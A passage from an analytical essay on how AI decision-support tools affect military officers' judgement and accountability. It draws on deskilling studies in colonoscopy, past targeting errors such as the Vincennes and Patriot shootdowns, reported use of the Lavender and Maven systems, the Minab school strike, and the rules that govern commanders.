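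Hovd's example is the American drone campaign against the Taliban and al-Qaeda. Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, argued that using drones did not in itself violate the law of war, and that the United States had attacked enemy leaders from the air since the Second World War. Hovd objects that drones made such strikes cheap enough to carry out on a far larger scale, so that whole communities lived under aircraft that might attack at any time. An operator could judge each strike carefully and never see this harm, because it came from the campaign as a whole. Hovd therefore expects deskilling mainly among military leaders, who are responsible for what the force does collectively.

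Calling this deskilling is a little odd, since the leaders have lost no ability and only face a harder problem. But Hovd is right that tests of operators would not detect it. At the pace of the American campaign against Iran, a general could have excellent judgement about one building but very little idea of how hundreds of strikes a day affect a country.

Hovd is also fairly relaxed about moral knowledge moving from officers into software and procedures, provided the institution keeps it, but this seems too optimistic. If a force retires its last analysts who can assess a target without the software, it may still have a good program, but nobody will be able to tell when the program stops working well. The institution would then be unable to check its own work, which is much the same loss Vallor feared for the individual supervisor.

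### What happened to doctors' skills

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied how doctors who regularly used AI performed without it. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, partly to find adenomas, growths that can become cancer. The AI marks possible growths on the screen. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises the design and results. The researchers looked back at colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4 per cent) and in 145 of 648 patients after (22.4 per cent). If the earlier rate had continued, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more patients.

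The difference of six percentage points is unlikely to be chance, although the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5. Its cause is much harder to establish because nobody assigned patients at random. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, for example if doctors tended to use the AI for patients they thought were at higher risk. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggested that the workload might be responsible, because the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI was introduced. Tired or hurried doctors may miss more whether or not they have used AI.

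In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Before the trial, six had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies and seven between 100 and 1,000. The researchers counted patients in whom the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, a measure related but not identical to the Polish one.

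| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish, experienced (adenomas) | 28.4% | Not compared | 22.4% |
| Norwegian, experienced (polyps) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norwegian, less experienced (polyps) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group did reliably worse after the AI was removed. Yuichi Mori co-wrote both studies, so the different results do not come from rival research groups.

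But the Norwegian trial does not show that the Polish result was wrong. Its margin of error for the experienced doctors ranges from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about two, so it cannot exclude a decline nearly as large as the Polish one. These doctors also found no more polyps with the AI than without it. If they paid it little attention, we would not expect using it to weaken their skill. Some of the less experienced doctors did very few colonoscopies in the last phase (one did only 14), and the mix of patients had changed by then.

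The two studies also tested doctors at different times. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when they worked without it, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may fade once doctors stop using AI. An officer whose system fails in the middle of a battle is more like the Polish doctors, because she will have been relying on it until then and will not have months to recover her skills.

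Other research on colonoscopy suggests how a decline could happen. An eye-tracking study by Troya and others found that doctors' eyes travelled less across the screen when AI was marking possible polyps. They may have been waiting for the marks instead of searching. But a three-year study by Okumura and others, discussed by Pedersen and colleagues, found that detection without AI did not decline after AI was introduced. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved faster, while the weaker ones hardly changed. Doctors also learn from ordinary experience over three years, which could hide a loss caused by AI.

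Budzyń and colleagues call their study hypothesis-generating and ask for rigorous trials in a reply printed alongside a letter from van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They also point out that if doctors in a trial use AI for some patients and not for others, and using it makes their unaided work worse, the trial will overstate how much AI helps. A military trial could have the same flaw if the same officers alternated between working with and without a targeting system.

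### Pilots and learners

The reply also compares the doctors with pilots, and cites Haslbeck and Hoermann's 2016 study *Flying the needles* as finding that excessive automation had diminished pilots' manual skills. Pilots are a useful comparison because, like officers, they must sometimes take over from a machine at short notice. But besides flying by hand, a pilot must keep track of the aircraft's position, notice when an instrument has failed and decide what to do next. These tasks are closer to an officer's work, so a decline in pilots' ability to do them would be stronger evidence about command than a decline in manual skill.

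Learners raise a different problem because they may never acquire the skill in the first place. With AI, the less experienced Norwegian doctors found polyps in 39.5 per cent of patients, compared with 31.9 per cent before. Pedersen and colleagues had expected the improvement to last after they removed the AI. The rate instead fell to 36.3 per cent, which was not reliably better than the original rate once the researchers allowed for which doctor had done each examination. The AI seems to have helped the doctors find polyps without teaching them to find more on their own, although the last phase included so few examinations that a modest benefit could have gone undetected.

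A lieutenant who learns targeting with AI from her first day might therefore have excellent results and little skill of her own. To find out, her superiors would have to take the software away for a while and see what she could do, a test that Shaw and Nave's chatbot experiments did not include. The trainee doctors had at least done 100 colonoscopies each before the trial began, whereas a lieutenant who has never assessed a target unaided has no earlier performance to return to.

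### Whether these findings apply to moral judgement

A fall in doctors' adenoma detection is not enough to conclude that officers will lose their sense of proportion. Whether a patient has polyps is a question with a definite answer, and a laboratory can often confirm what the doctor finds, but no test can confirm an officer's judgement of how much risk to civilians a target justifies.

The findings apply best to noticing, which is one part of moral judgement. A major who reviews only the area around a flagged vehicle may miss the children at the edge of the picture, much as a doctor waiting for the software's marks may stop searching the rest of the bowel. If she misses them, her compassion and knowledge of the law will not help, because she will not know they are there. The medical evidence makes it plausible that officers would notice less when relying on AI, but does not establish it.

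An officer must also weigh what she notices, which is a different ability. Hovd gives a reason to expect this ability to last longer: officers practise fairness, honesty and concern for others at home and throughout their careers, whatever software they use at work. But errors of weighing are harder to detect. A hospital can count the adenomas a doctor misses, whereas there may be no such count to show that an officer has gradually come to accept more civilian deaths for less important targets, and her colleagues' standards may have shifted with hers.

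Studies of military personnel do not yet show whether judgement weakens when AI does the work. Ringquist and Thompson make an argument but report no measurements. Tossell and colleagues asked cadets the moral question only at the end of their time with an adviser, so the answers cannot show whether the cadets' judgement had changed. Caspar and colleagues compared different men at different stages of training, and they studied orders, not AI.

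A better study would test the same officers without a decision-support system twice, once before they began using one and again a year or two later. The test cases would include easily overlooked facts, such as an ambulance parked behind a barracks, and decisions on which experienced officers broadly agree. A comparison group would have to do similar work without the system for the same period, because officers also change with age, promotion and experience of war. Researchers should also test officers who had never worked without AI. Even from a good study of this kind, a force would learn little about Hovd's concern. Researchers would also have to examine whether senior leaders still notice what their campaign is doing as a whole.

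### Freed attention and simulated practice

Van de Sande and colleagues dispute that a decline in one skill is necessarily a loss. They describe the Polish result as *skill reallocation*. When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and turn their attention to something else. A doctor who no longer has to watch every frame for polyps might take more care to expose the whole surface of the bowel and to judge which growths matter. They think this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills people need when the AI is absent or misleading.

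An officer could benefit in the same way if software collated the reports and her staff spent the hour they saved finding out who lives in the building. Biggar's reply that drone pilots are differently skilled depends on a similar exchange. The doctors studied by Budzyń and colleagues may also have shifted their effort to other skills, but the researchers did not measure whether they got better at anything else. AI does not always save time, either. Both groups of Norwegian doctors took longer over their examinations while using it.

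Where AI saves time, the institution decides how its people use that time. If a force raises its daily number of targets as soon as its staff work faster, they have no more time for each decision than before, and possibly less. The case for reallocating saved time to judgement is therefore strongest where commanders hold the pace steady, but they are under considerable pressure to increase it.

AI could also give officers more practice by generating realistic cases for them to judge. Vallor doubts that simulations have enough "situational richness and moral gravity" to produce real virtue. She is probably right about gravity, since no one's life is at stake in a simulation. But by her first premise, virtue also requires repetition and correction, and war often provides too little of both. An officer who approves a strike may never learn who was in the building, while the instructor who designed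 an exercise can explain within minutes what the officer overlooked. Officers could also judge more doubtful targets in a week of such exercises than in a year at some headquarters.

Vallor herself suggests two ways AI might improve moral skill. Software could draw soldiers' attention to morally important features of a battlefield, or it could show them how well their pattern of decisions fits the standards of their profession. The second use looks more promising, because an officer who relies on software to point out schools may stop looking for them. With feedback, she still makes her own decisions first. She might then learn that she spent half as long on targets in poor districts as on those in rich ones, which she could hardly have noticed unaided.

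## Military cases in which officers relied on machines

The researchers who tested cadets knew the right answers in advance, but investigators of a real attack have to work out what the machine showed, what the officer could have known, how long the officer had to decide and who was held responsible for the result. They have done this fairly well for some older cases, but much less well for recent ones that involve AI.

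### The Vincennes and the Patriot batteries

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when an aircraft took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran also used for fighters. The ship's Aegis combat system recorded that the aircraft was climbing and transmitting a civilian identification code. Crew members nevertheless told Captain Will Rogers that it was an F-14 fighter descending towards them. He fired two missiles, which killed all 290 people aboard Iran Air Flight 655.

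The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that Rogers had less than four minutes between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. The aircraft had not answered the ship's radio warnings. A year earlier, an Iraqi aircraft had killed 37 sailors on another American ship, the USS Stark. Fogarty concluded that the recorded data were accurate and that stress and the expectation of an attack had probably led the crew to misread them. Aegis supplied numbers but did not label the aircraft an airliner, so the case only partly supports Kahn and colleagues' use of it as an example of people wrongly overruling a machine. The large displays in front of Rogers also left out altitude, so he depended on sailors to read it to him correctly. The Navy punished nobody. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million, without admitting legal liability.

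In the 2003 Iraq war, Patriot air-defence crews acted on incorrect classifications by their software and shot down a British Tornado in March and an American F/A-18 in April, killing three airmen. The software had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar, and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. According to the British board of inquiry, the crew that fired on the Tornado had about a minute to decide. The aircraft did not respond to their identification signal, and they had little other information because their battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived. Their training had focused more on recognising threats than on spotting false alarms.

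The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Patriot operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained its crews to trust the software. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the main phase of the war, but the Patriots engaged only nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. With so many friendly aircraft flying, even a very low rate of misclassification was likely to cause a death. The crews were in what Elish calls the moral crumple zone, although both reviews focused more on the system's design, procedures and communications than on the people who fired.

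Trusting the machine's data more would probably have saved the airliner, but the three airmen might have lived if the other crew had been more sceptical of the machine's labels. General advice to trust or distrust machines would therefore have been useless to these crews, who each needed a quick way to check one particular fact.

### An error that needed no AI

Officers also kill and injure the wrong people without any software. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan, in August 2009. They were 20 hours into a 27-hour battle, had taken casualties and had climbed from 7,000 to 10,000 feet. Intercepted radio messages indicated that the enemy was tracking the patrol and closing in. Ramos's snipers reported enemy movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to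 fire, but they fired on the wrong location. Two Rangers were wounded, and one nearly lost his sight.

Ramos had three sources that agreed, which is more than many officers get, but they may not have been independent. Soldiers who have just heard that the enemy is near are more likely to see an enemy in any movement, as the crew of the Vincennes probably did. Ramos thinks AI that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. But the reports he received did not contradict each other, so AI could have done this only if it had information he lacked, such as the exact position of every Ranger on the ridge.

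He uses the story to argue that a human must decide whether to kill in close ground combat. A child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and soldiers have to infer which from context and behaviour. In his view, AI only compares inputs with statistical patterns and cannot make that judgement. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there are fewer things to confuse with a target.

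The story does not support this conclusion very well, since an experienced officer with elite troops used his judgement and got it wrong. It is better evidence about responsibility. As soon as Ramos heard the panicked radio call, he told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his, which a machine could not have done. He might have said so less readily if software had picked the location, since the Belgian cadets felt slightly less responsible when an AI had advised them. One officer's memory of one battle, 17 years later, also cannot show how often people make such mistakes.

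### Petrov's false alarm

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre when its satellite system indicated that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. He had a few minutes to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He told them it was a false alarm. Sunlight reflected from clouds had apparently triggered the warning.

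*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) attributes Petrov's decision to intuition and treats it as a kind of disobedience that a more automated system might not allow. But Petrov also had reasons. He thought an American first strike would involve hundreds of missiles rather than five, he did not fully trust the new warning system, and ground radar showed nothing. He compared the machine's report with what a real attack would probably look like, which an officer can do without knowing how the software works.

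Stanislav Petrov could not have launched anything himself, and the Soviet leaders might also have doubted the warning, so it goes too far to say that he alone prevented a nuclear war. He later said that he had been only about half sure that the warning was false. If the Americans had really begun with a small attack, the same reasoning would have led him to a disastrous mistake, so the outcome depended on some luck as well as his good judgement. His superiors praised him at first and then reprimanded him for failing to keep his log up to date.

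The public only learned what he had done in the 1990s, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. Less dramatic cases usually leave no trace. If a captain rejects a recommended target because she suspects it is a clinic, the clinic stays open and nobody holds an inquiry. Wrong strikes leave bodies and wreckage, so they are much easier to count. A collection of known cases will therefore make officers who work with machines look worse than they are, and nobody can estimate by how much.

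### Target recommendations in Gaza

In November 2023 and April 2024, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported on two Israeli systems in *+972 Magazine* and its Hebrew partner *Local Call*. One, the Gospel, recommended buildings to attack. The other, Lavender, rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Abraham's sources for Lavender, six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war, said that it had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants in the first weeks, and that the army had approved its use after a sample check found it about 90 per cent accurate.

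One officer said he had spent about 20 seconds on each person, mostly to make sure that the target was a man. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) cites these reports as an example of oversight in name only, in which officers neither examined nor understood how the system classified people. The check's brevity matters less than what it could detect, because even ten minutes spent confirming a target's sex would not show whether he was a fighter. The groups' fighters are men, so a woman on the list was an obvious mistake, but a male teacher or policeman whom the software had wrongly marked would pass. If a tenth of 37,000 people were wrongly marked, the check would have approved as targets nearly all of the men among those 3,700.

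The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is a militant. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people the army could attack. It said that analysts had to verify independently that each target met the requirements of international law and of the army's own orders.

The two sides disagree partly about words, since software that combines records and ranks people could be called a database, and partly about the factual question of whether officers verified targets independently. The six officers have some credibility because they were describing their own side's conduct, and in part their own, but they were unnamed, and six people cannot speak for every unit. The army presumably has logs that would settle the matter. Outsiders cannot inspect those logs, so they cannot connect a particular death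 with a particular recommendation or ask the officer who approved it to explain the decision.

In *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”*, Küsters argues that time pressure, automation bias, a lack of transparency and inexperience make human control an illusion in Gaza, Iran and Ukraine. If Abraham's sources are right, human control was an illusion in the 20-second approvals. That doesn't prove it was an illusion in every decision in the three wars, and the Iranian campaign already looks different in some respects.

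### Maven in the war with Iran

The United States used the Maven Smart System from the first day of its war with Iran, when US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. In *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI*, an opinion article in a student newspaper, Gupta (2026) relays the *Washington Post*'s report that Maven suggested targets, gave their precise coordinates and ranked them by importance. Palantir built Maven to run partly on Claude, Anthropic's language model.

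War on the Rocks calculates that a thousand strikes in a day leave about 86 seconds for each decision. This assumes that one person made the decisions one after another during the attack, but staff prepared many of the targets beforehand, and a large headquarters can review many at once. An officer may therefore have had much longer than 86 seconds for some targets and less for others. No public record gives the actual times.

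Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, the American headquarters for the Middle East, has said that humans will always make the final decision about what to shoot. Gupta replies that a signature is not the same as control. He is right about that, but he has no evidence about how carefully American officers examined most of the thousand targets.

Officers without AI also misjudge what they see. In August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed 10 civilians because human analysts misidentified their target. Nobody has published a comparison of similar targets with and without Maven, so we don't know whether the software makes such errors more or less common. War on the Rocks notes that reviewers of the Kabul strike could at least reconstruct what the analysts had seen and assumed, and learn from it. Like Chapa, it warns that opaque AI could make this difficult.

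### What investigators have established about Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, missiles destroyed the Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, southern Iran. Most recent reports put the dead at more than 150, including at least 123 children, while Iran gives a total of 168. As of March, the American government had not confirmed any figure.

Some of the best evidence is public. Until 2015, the school's land belonged to a neighbouring naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Commercial satellite images described in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) indicate that walls and entrances separated the school from the base by 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. The Week's *Inquiry blames US for deadly strike on Iran school* (2026) quotes the Associated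 Press as reporting that online maps labelled the building as a school and that the school had a website full of information about its pupils and teachers.

The most authoritative published finding is from the United Nations' fact-finding mission on Iran, which reported in September 2026 that there were reasonable grounds to believe the United States had carried out the strike. According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, the mission also found reasonable grounds to believe that this strike and another in Lamerd, which killed 22 people, were war crimes because they were indiscriminate. The mission said the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, and that this failure went beyond negligence. Its report is not binding, and "reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply.

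Banafsheh Zand, an Iranian-American journalist, told Fox News in March that the school taught the children of Revolutionary Guard sailors, and she questioned the death toll. The toll needs independent confirmation, but the sailors' children are civilians, and their parents' work does not make their school a military target.

So an officer could have quickly discovered that the building was a school. The colonel in the warehouse case had no check that would have exposed her error, but somebody at Central Command could have opened an online map, even at the pace of the first day. Checking 1,000 targets against recent images and maps at five minutes each takes 83 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 11 people. Some targets would have needed much longer, but probably not this one.

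### What unnamed officials have said

Nearly everything else comes from anonymous sources. A few days after the strike, Stewart and Ali, in *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*, quoted two American officials who thought US forces were probably responsible but did not rule out that new evidence could clear them. Within two weeks, several news organisations had reported a preliminary Pentagon finding that Central Command had made a targeting mistake. According to the *New York Times*, Central Command had used outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency, and investigators did not yet understand how it had received the data or why nobody had checked the data repeatedly.

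The fullest account is a Bloomberg investigation that the Los Angeles Times carried in September. Officials who took part in the Pentagon's inquiry told Bloomberg that no single decision had caused the disaster. An analyst had noticed changes to the site as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. Maven therefore listed the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility and included it among the recommended targets for the first day. Work on target lists that used to take hours took several minutes.

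The officials also said that Pete Hegseth's Pentagon had cut the teams that help to protect civilians by about 90 per cent, and Central Command's team from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the school. Such reviews had become routine but were not compulsory, and the officials could not say whether one would have exposed the mistake.

These sources had direct knowledge, and their account fits the satellite images and the earlier reports of outdated data. But they may have had motives to stress some causes over others, such as the cuts if they had opposed them, or the software if they had worked on the target list. Outsiders cannot compare their account with the documents until the Pentagon publishes its report.

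### What part AI played

It is not known whether Maven was the first to suggest the school as a target. A former senior defence official warned the *Washington Post* against assuming so, because the site had probably been on American target lists for years. This is compatible with Bloomberg's account, since Maven could have raised the priority of an entry it had not created. No published evidence suggests that image-recognition software misclassified the playground as a barracks.

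More specifically, the officials said that some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old information and inconsistencies in the intelligence about a target. Bloomberg could not establish why the staff expected this. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

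Both sides could be right. The software may have done everything it was designed to do while its users believed that it did more. If so, this was the form of automation bias that the West Point and drone experiments left out. Even if people at Central Command accepted no bad advice about the school, they could have taken the absence of a warning as a sign that a person or a system had checked.

An officer can guard against this by asking what a system does not check. Palantir staff were available to answer that question at Central Command's headquarters, where they kept the software running. Two people familiar with the company's contracts said that users often come to understand such tools differently from what the contracts specify. The commanders who put Maven at the centre of their work had a duty to correct that misunderstanding, and they were better placed to do so than a captain on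 the night shift.

After the strike, according to a person familiar with the matter, Palantir gave Maven the ability to recheck intelligence and flag facts that would disqualify a target. The new function has reportedly caught some anomalies. This is an improvement, and War on the Rocks similarly proposes using AI to challenge each recommendation on legal, ethical and strategic grounds. But staff who wrongly believed that the software was already checking their intelligence may check even less themselves now that it does. Their commanders need to find out how many errors the new function misses.

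The public record also omits who approved the strike, how long that person looked at the target and whether the screen gave the age of the intelligence. Accounts differ about the timing of the attack. A weapons expert consulted by Reuters thought the explosions were nearly simultaneous, while captions on press photographs from the site refer to two strikes about 40 minutes apart. If the captions are right, somebody may have had a chance to stop the second strike.

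### An inquiry without a published result

Hegseth announced in March that a general from outside Central Command would lead a formal investigation. Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026) quotes him as saying, "We'll get to the truth and we'll share it when we have it." Bloomberg's sources said in September that the report had been nearly complete for months. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* cited unnamed sources saying that Hegseth's advisers intended to withhold it until at least after the congressional elections. RIA Novosti's *Хегсет* (2026) reports that Hegseth said on 20 October that the inquiry was continuing and that he would publish the results when the time came.

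Members of Congress have tried to force the Pentagon to release the report. In June, senators sought to withhold Hegseth's travel funds until he submitted it, according to ABC News' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds* (2026). A provision in the House's defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it. The Pentagon could put off that deadline indefinitely by continuing to call its inquiry unfinished.

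Sputnik's *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026), a Russian state outlet's summary of a report by Iran's Press TV, says that Tehran has begun legal proceedings in the United States and four European countries and is considering going to the International Criminal Court. Some of the cases had apparently still to be registered in November. Both outlets have an interest in making the effort sound substantial.

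According to Bloomberg's sources, some people in the Pentagon knew within hours that the United States was responsible. In July, more than four months after the strike, President Trump said he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what had happened in Minab. Ramos admitted his mistake to his commander immediately. Some officers may have been as frank with investigators, but the families and American citizens have no way of knowing.

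### Safeguards that might have changed the outcome

With hindsight, one can suggest a measure for each wrong attack that would probably have prevented it, or at least made it less likely. The entries for Gaza and Minab depend on the unnamed sources being right.

| Case | Measure | Who could have provided it |
|---|---|---|
| Vincennes | A display that makes clear whether an aircraft is climbing or descending | The Navy and the system's designers |
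| Patriot | Narrower rules for classifying missiles, and a link to other units' radar | The Army and the system's designers |
| Ramos's platoon | Confirmation of every Ranger's position before firing | Ramos, if the terrain and the radios allowed it |
| Gaza | A check of the evidence that the man is a fighter | The commanders who set the review procedure |
| Minab | A recent image and a map check for every fixed target | Central Command, before the war began |

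In most of these cases, the last person to approve the attack didn't have time to make up for the missing safeguard. Even a very humble Patriot crew would have had only a minute to decide, with a target that the system had labelled wrongly and no link to the wider air picture. This supports Devitt's view that institutions put good people in positions where they can hardly decide well. It doesn't excuse officers as a group, because officers helped to choose the procedures, displays and deadlines, usually years earlier and at a higher rank.

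Every safeguard also carries a risk that people tend to overlook in hindsight. If the aircraft approaching the Vincennes had been an F-14, a captain who waited for better information might have lost his ship. The attack on the Stark had shown this danger. Checking the school in Minab carried much less risk. Officials wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, so delay carried some military risk, but the building could not move and nobody inside it was threatening an American. An officer who doubted the target could have left it off the first day's list.

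## How officers answer to law, government and the public

An officer answers to her superiors, and the most senior officers answer to a civilian minister, who answers to an elected legislature. Courts can review some of what they all do, and the public judges the result. Each needs information that someone else holds. That information may not be passed on even after investigators have done their work, as when the Pentagon reportedly withheld a nearly finished report on the Minab strike.

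### From the officer to the public

The colonel who struck the flour store owes her general an account of what she decided, what evidence she had and what she could not check. Software can make that account more accurate by logging the recommendation, its score and how long she spent on it, but the log will not contain her reasons unless she adds them. According to Military Times, Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told the congressional commission that also heard Chapa, "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." A general who sees only a list of approvals learns little beyond how fast his staff are working.

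The hearing opened with an account of a decision that such a log would hardly capture. In 2004 Nick Ellison, an American squad leader, came upon two young men firing a machine gun from a car in Kirkuk, Iraq. He caught one man's eye, saw panic and told his soldiers to hold fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. If Ellison had been rejecting a target on a screen, the log might have shown only the rejection, and his superiors could have mistaken his good judgement for hesitation.

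Information also has to pass down the chain of command. Steven Feldstein told the commission that if commanders decide how much civilian harm is acceptable, the machine works within a limit that people have set. Whoever chose that limit should attach their name to it. Otherwise an inquiry may question a colonel about a number she received only as a software setting.

The minister cannot read thousands of log entries, so he needs a summary of how often a system is wrong, how often officers overrule it and what they disagree about. AI can find patterns in a year of strike records that no staff would find by reading them. But it can also summarise four analysts' reports and leave out one analyst's doubts about the target. The officer who signs the summary should check that it still includes the most serious objection.

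Legislators depend largely on what the minister sends them. US law requires the Pentagon to report on civilian casualties every year, but not to say whether AI contributed to any of them. In March 2026, more than 120 House Democrats had to ask by letter whether the Pentagon had used Maven to identify the Minab school as a target. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA proposed adding AI's involvement to the annual report. This would take little work, but a yes or no would be too vague. In Bloomberg's account of Minab, Maven relied on an outdated entry in another database, so the Pentagon would need to state whether software had found, checked or ranked a target, or assessed the damage.

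A court needs to know what an official knew when she acted and why she acted. Stored inputs can prove this better than memory can. But a language model can write a well-organised justification for almost any decision within minutes, including a past decision that an official made for no good reason. Judges and auditors therefore need to know when an official wrote down her reasons as well as what they were.

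Citizens see very little of this material. Some of it would help an enemy, but a state can publish casualty figures, error rates and inquiry findings without revealing how to defeat its sensors. Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch told the commission that information about military AI has often come from journalists and whistleblowers rather than from governments. The public therefore knows mostly what someone chose to leak, which is a poor basis for trust or blame.

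### What the rules ask of a commander

The Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles require its AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Responsibility requires personnel to exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care". Traceability requires the relevant personnel to have an appropriate understanding of the technology, and governability requires that they be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

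The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, reissued in 2023, requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Anyone who authorises or operates such a weapon must take appropriate care and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. Decision-support programs such as Maven probably fall outside the directive, although much of the testimony to the commission concerned them.

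Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy calls for an "AI-first" force that redesigns its workflows and operations around current AI. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) quotes the part headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". In that part, Hegseth instructed the department to put an "any lawful use" provision into every contract for AI services.

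The strategy does not seem to have repealed the 2020 principles. The 2023 directive ties AI in weapons to them, and in October 2026 the Government Accountability Office was still checking projects against the related tenets. But an officer who reads Hegseth's heading could reasonably conclude that she will be thanked less for delaying a system to meet the principles than for fielding it quickly.

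Britain's Ministry of Defence set out its AI policy in *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) and issued a more detailed directive in 2024. The policy requires clear human responsibility for every AI system throughout its life. The designated person should not accept this responsibility unless "satisfied that they can exercise control commensurate with the various risks". NATO's members, including Britain, adopted six principles in 2021, one of which calls for clear human responsibility "in order to ensure accountability".

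| Rule | Operative words | What it asks of a commander personally |
|---|---|---|
| US principles, 2020 | "appropriate levels of judgment and care" | Use care, understand the system well enough for her role and remain responsible |
| US weapons directive, 2023 | "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | Use the weapon with care and within the law and her orders |
| US strategy, 2026 | "any lawful use" | Set any limits beyond the law herself, since the supplier's contract will contain none |
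| UK policy, 2022 | "satisfied that they can exercise control" | Decline responsibility for a system she cannot adequately control |
| NATO principles, 2021 | "clear human responsibility shall apply" | Know who is responsible before anyone uses the system |

The British rule places the greatest demands on the individual officer, because it makes her own judgement a condition of taking charge and applies before anything has gone wrong. It is close to Filler's view that a commander must earn the authority to delegate lethal action. The word "satisfied" weakens the rule, since an ambitious officer can satisfy herself easily, and a colleague may replace an honest officer who declines to take charge.

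None of these rules specifies a number of minutes, a tolerable error rate or a minimum amount of independent evidence. There is a good reason for this, since a crew facing an incoming missile needs different rules from a staff reviewing a building. But it lets whoever sets the pace decide what "appropriate" means. A headquarters could fill the gap with its own orders, such as requiring a recent image for every fixed target.

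### Refusing, recording and reporting

In an American court martial, obeying an order is a defence unless the accused knew that the order was unlawful or "a person of ordinary sense and understanding" would have known it. The treaty that created the International Criminal Court, which Britain has joined and the United States has not, likewise rules out the defence if an order to commit a war crime was "manifestly unlawful".

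The major with forty targets can reject a recommendation on her screen without disobeying anybody, because it is not an order. Her position is harder if the general orders her to approve every target that scores above 80. That order may be unlawful, because the law of war requires people who decide on attacks to do what is feasible to verify their targets. But it is less obviously unlawful than an order to shoot prisoners, because its lawfulness depends partly on how reliable the scores are, which she may not know. The test of manifest unlawfulness therefore protects civilians less well when the fault lies in data that nobody present can see.

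She should tell the general that she cannot verify the targets, and ask for legal advice and for the order in writing. If there is time to check them and he still forbids it, she should refuse to approve the unchecked targets. The legal advice has to come from someone who feels free to give it. The Intercept (2026) reports that Hegseth's Pentagon has fired the military's top lawyers. A junior lawyer who remembers those firings may be slower to object.

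An officer should write down her reasons herself, before she knows how a strike turned out. If the program that recommended the target also drafts the reasons for approving it, an inquiry will not learn what she thought. At 30 seconds each, notes on 340 targets would take nearly three hours, so a force might require them only for rejected targets and for those near civilians. The notes should include what she did not check and who set the deadline.

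An officer also has a duty to report errors that did no harm. The false report that a Chinese ship was carrying nuclear components led to American planning but not to an attack. Other staffs can learn from such a mistake only if someone tells them which tool was involved and why people believed its output. Officers will report more of these errors if their superiors do not treat each report as an admission of guilt.

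### Promotion and discipline

The same duties apply to decisions about an officer's career. Members of American officer promotion boards swear to act "without prejudice or partiality". Suppose that software ranks 800 files and a board reads only the first 300 with care. The ranking has then largely determined the outcome for the other 500, though the board signs for all 800. By law, the board's proceedings are confidential. An officer who is not promoted can ask for a special board if the first one made a material error, but she is unlikely to be able to identify an error in a ranking she doesn't know exists. The armed force should therefore tell candidates that it uses such software, and let an auditor compare the ranking with the judgement of people who have not seen it.

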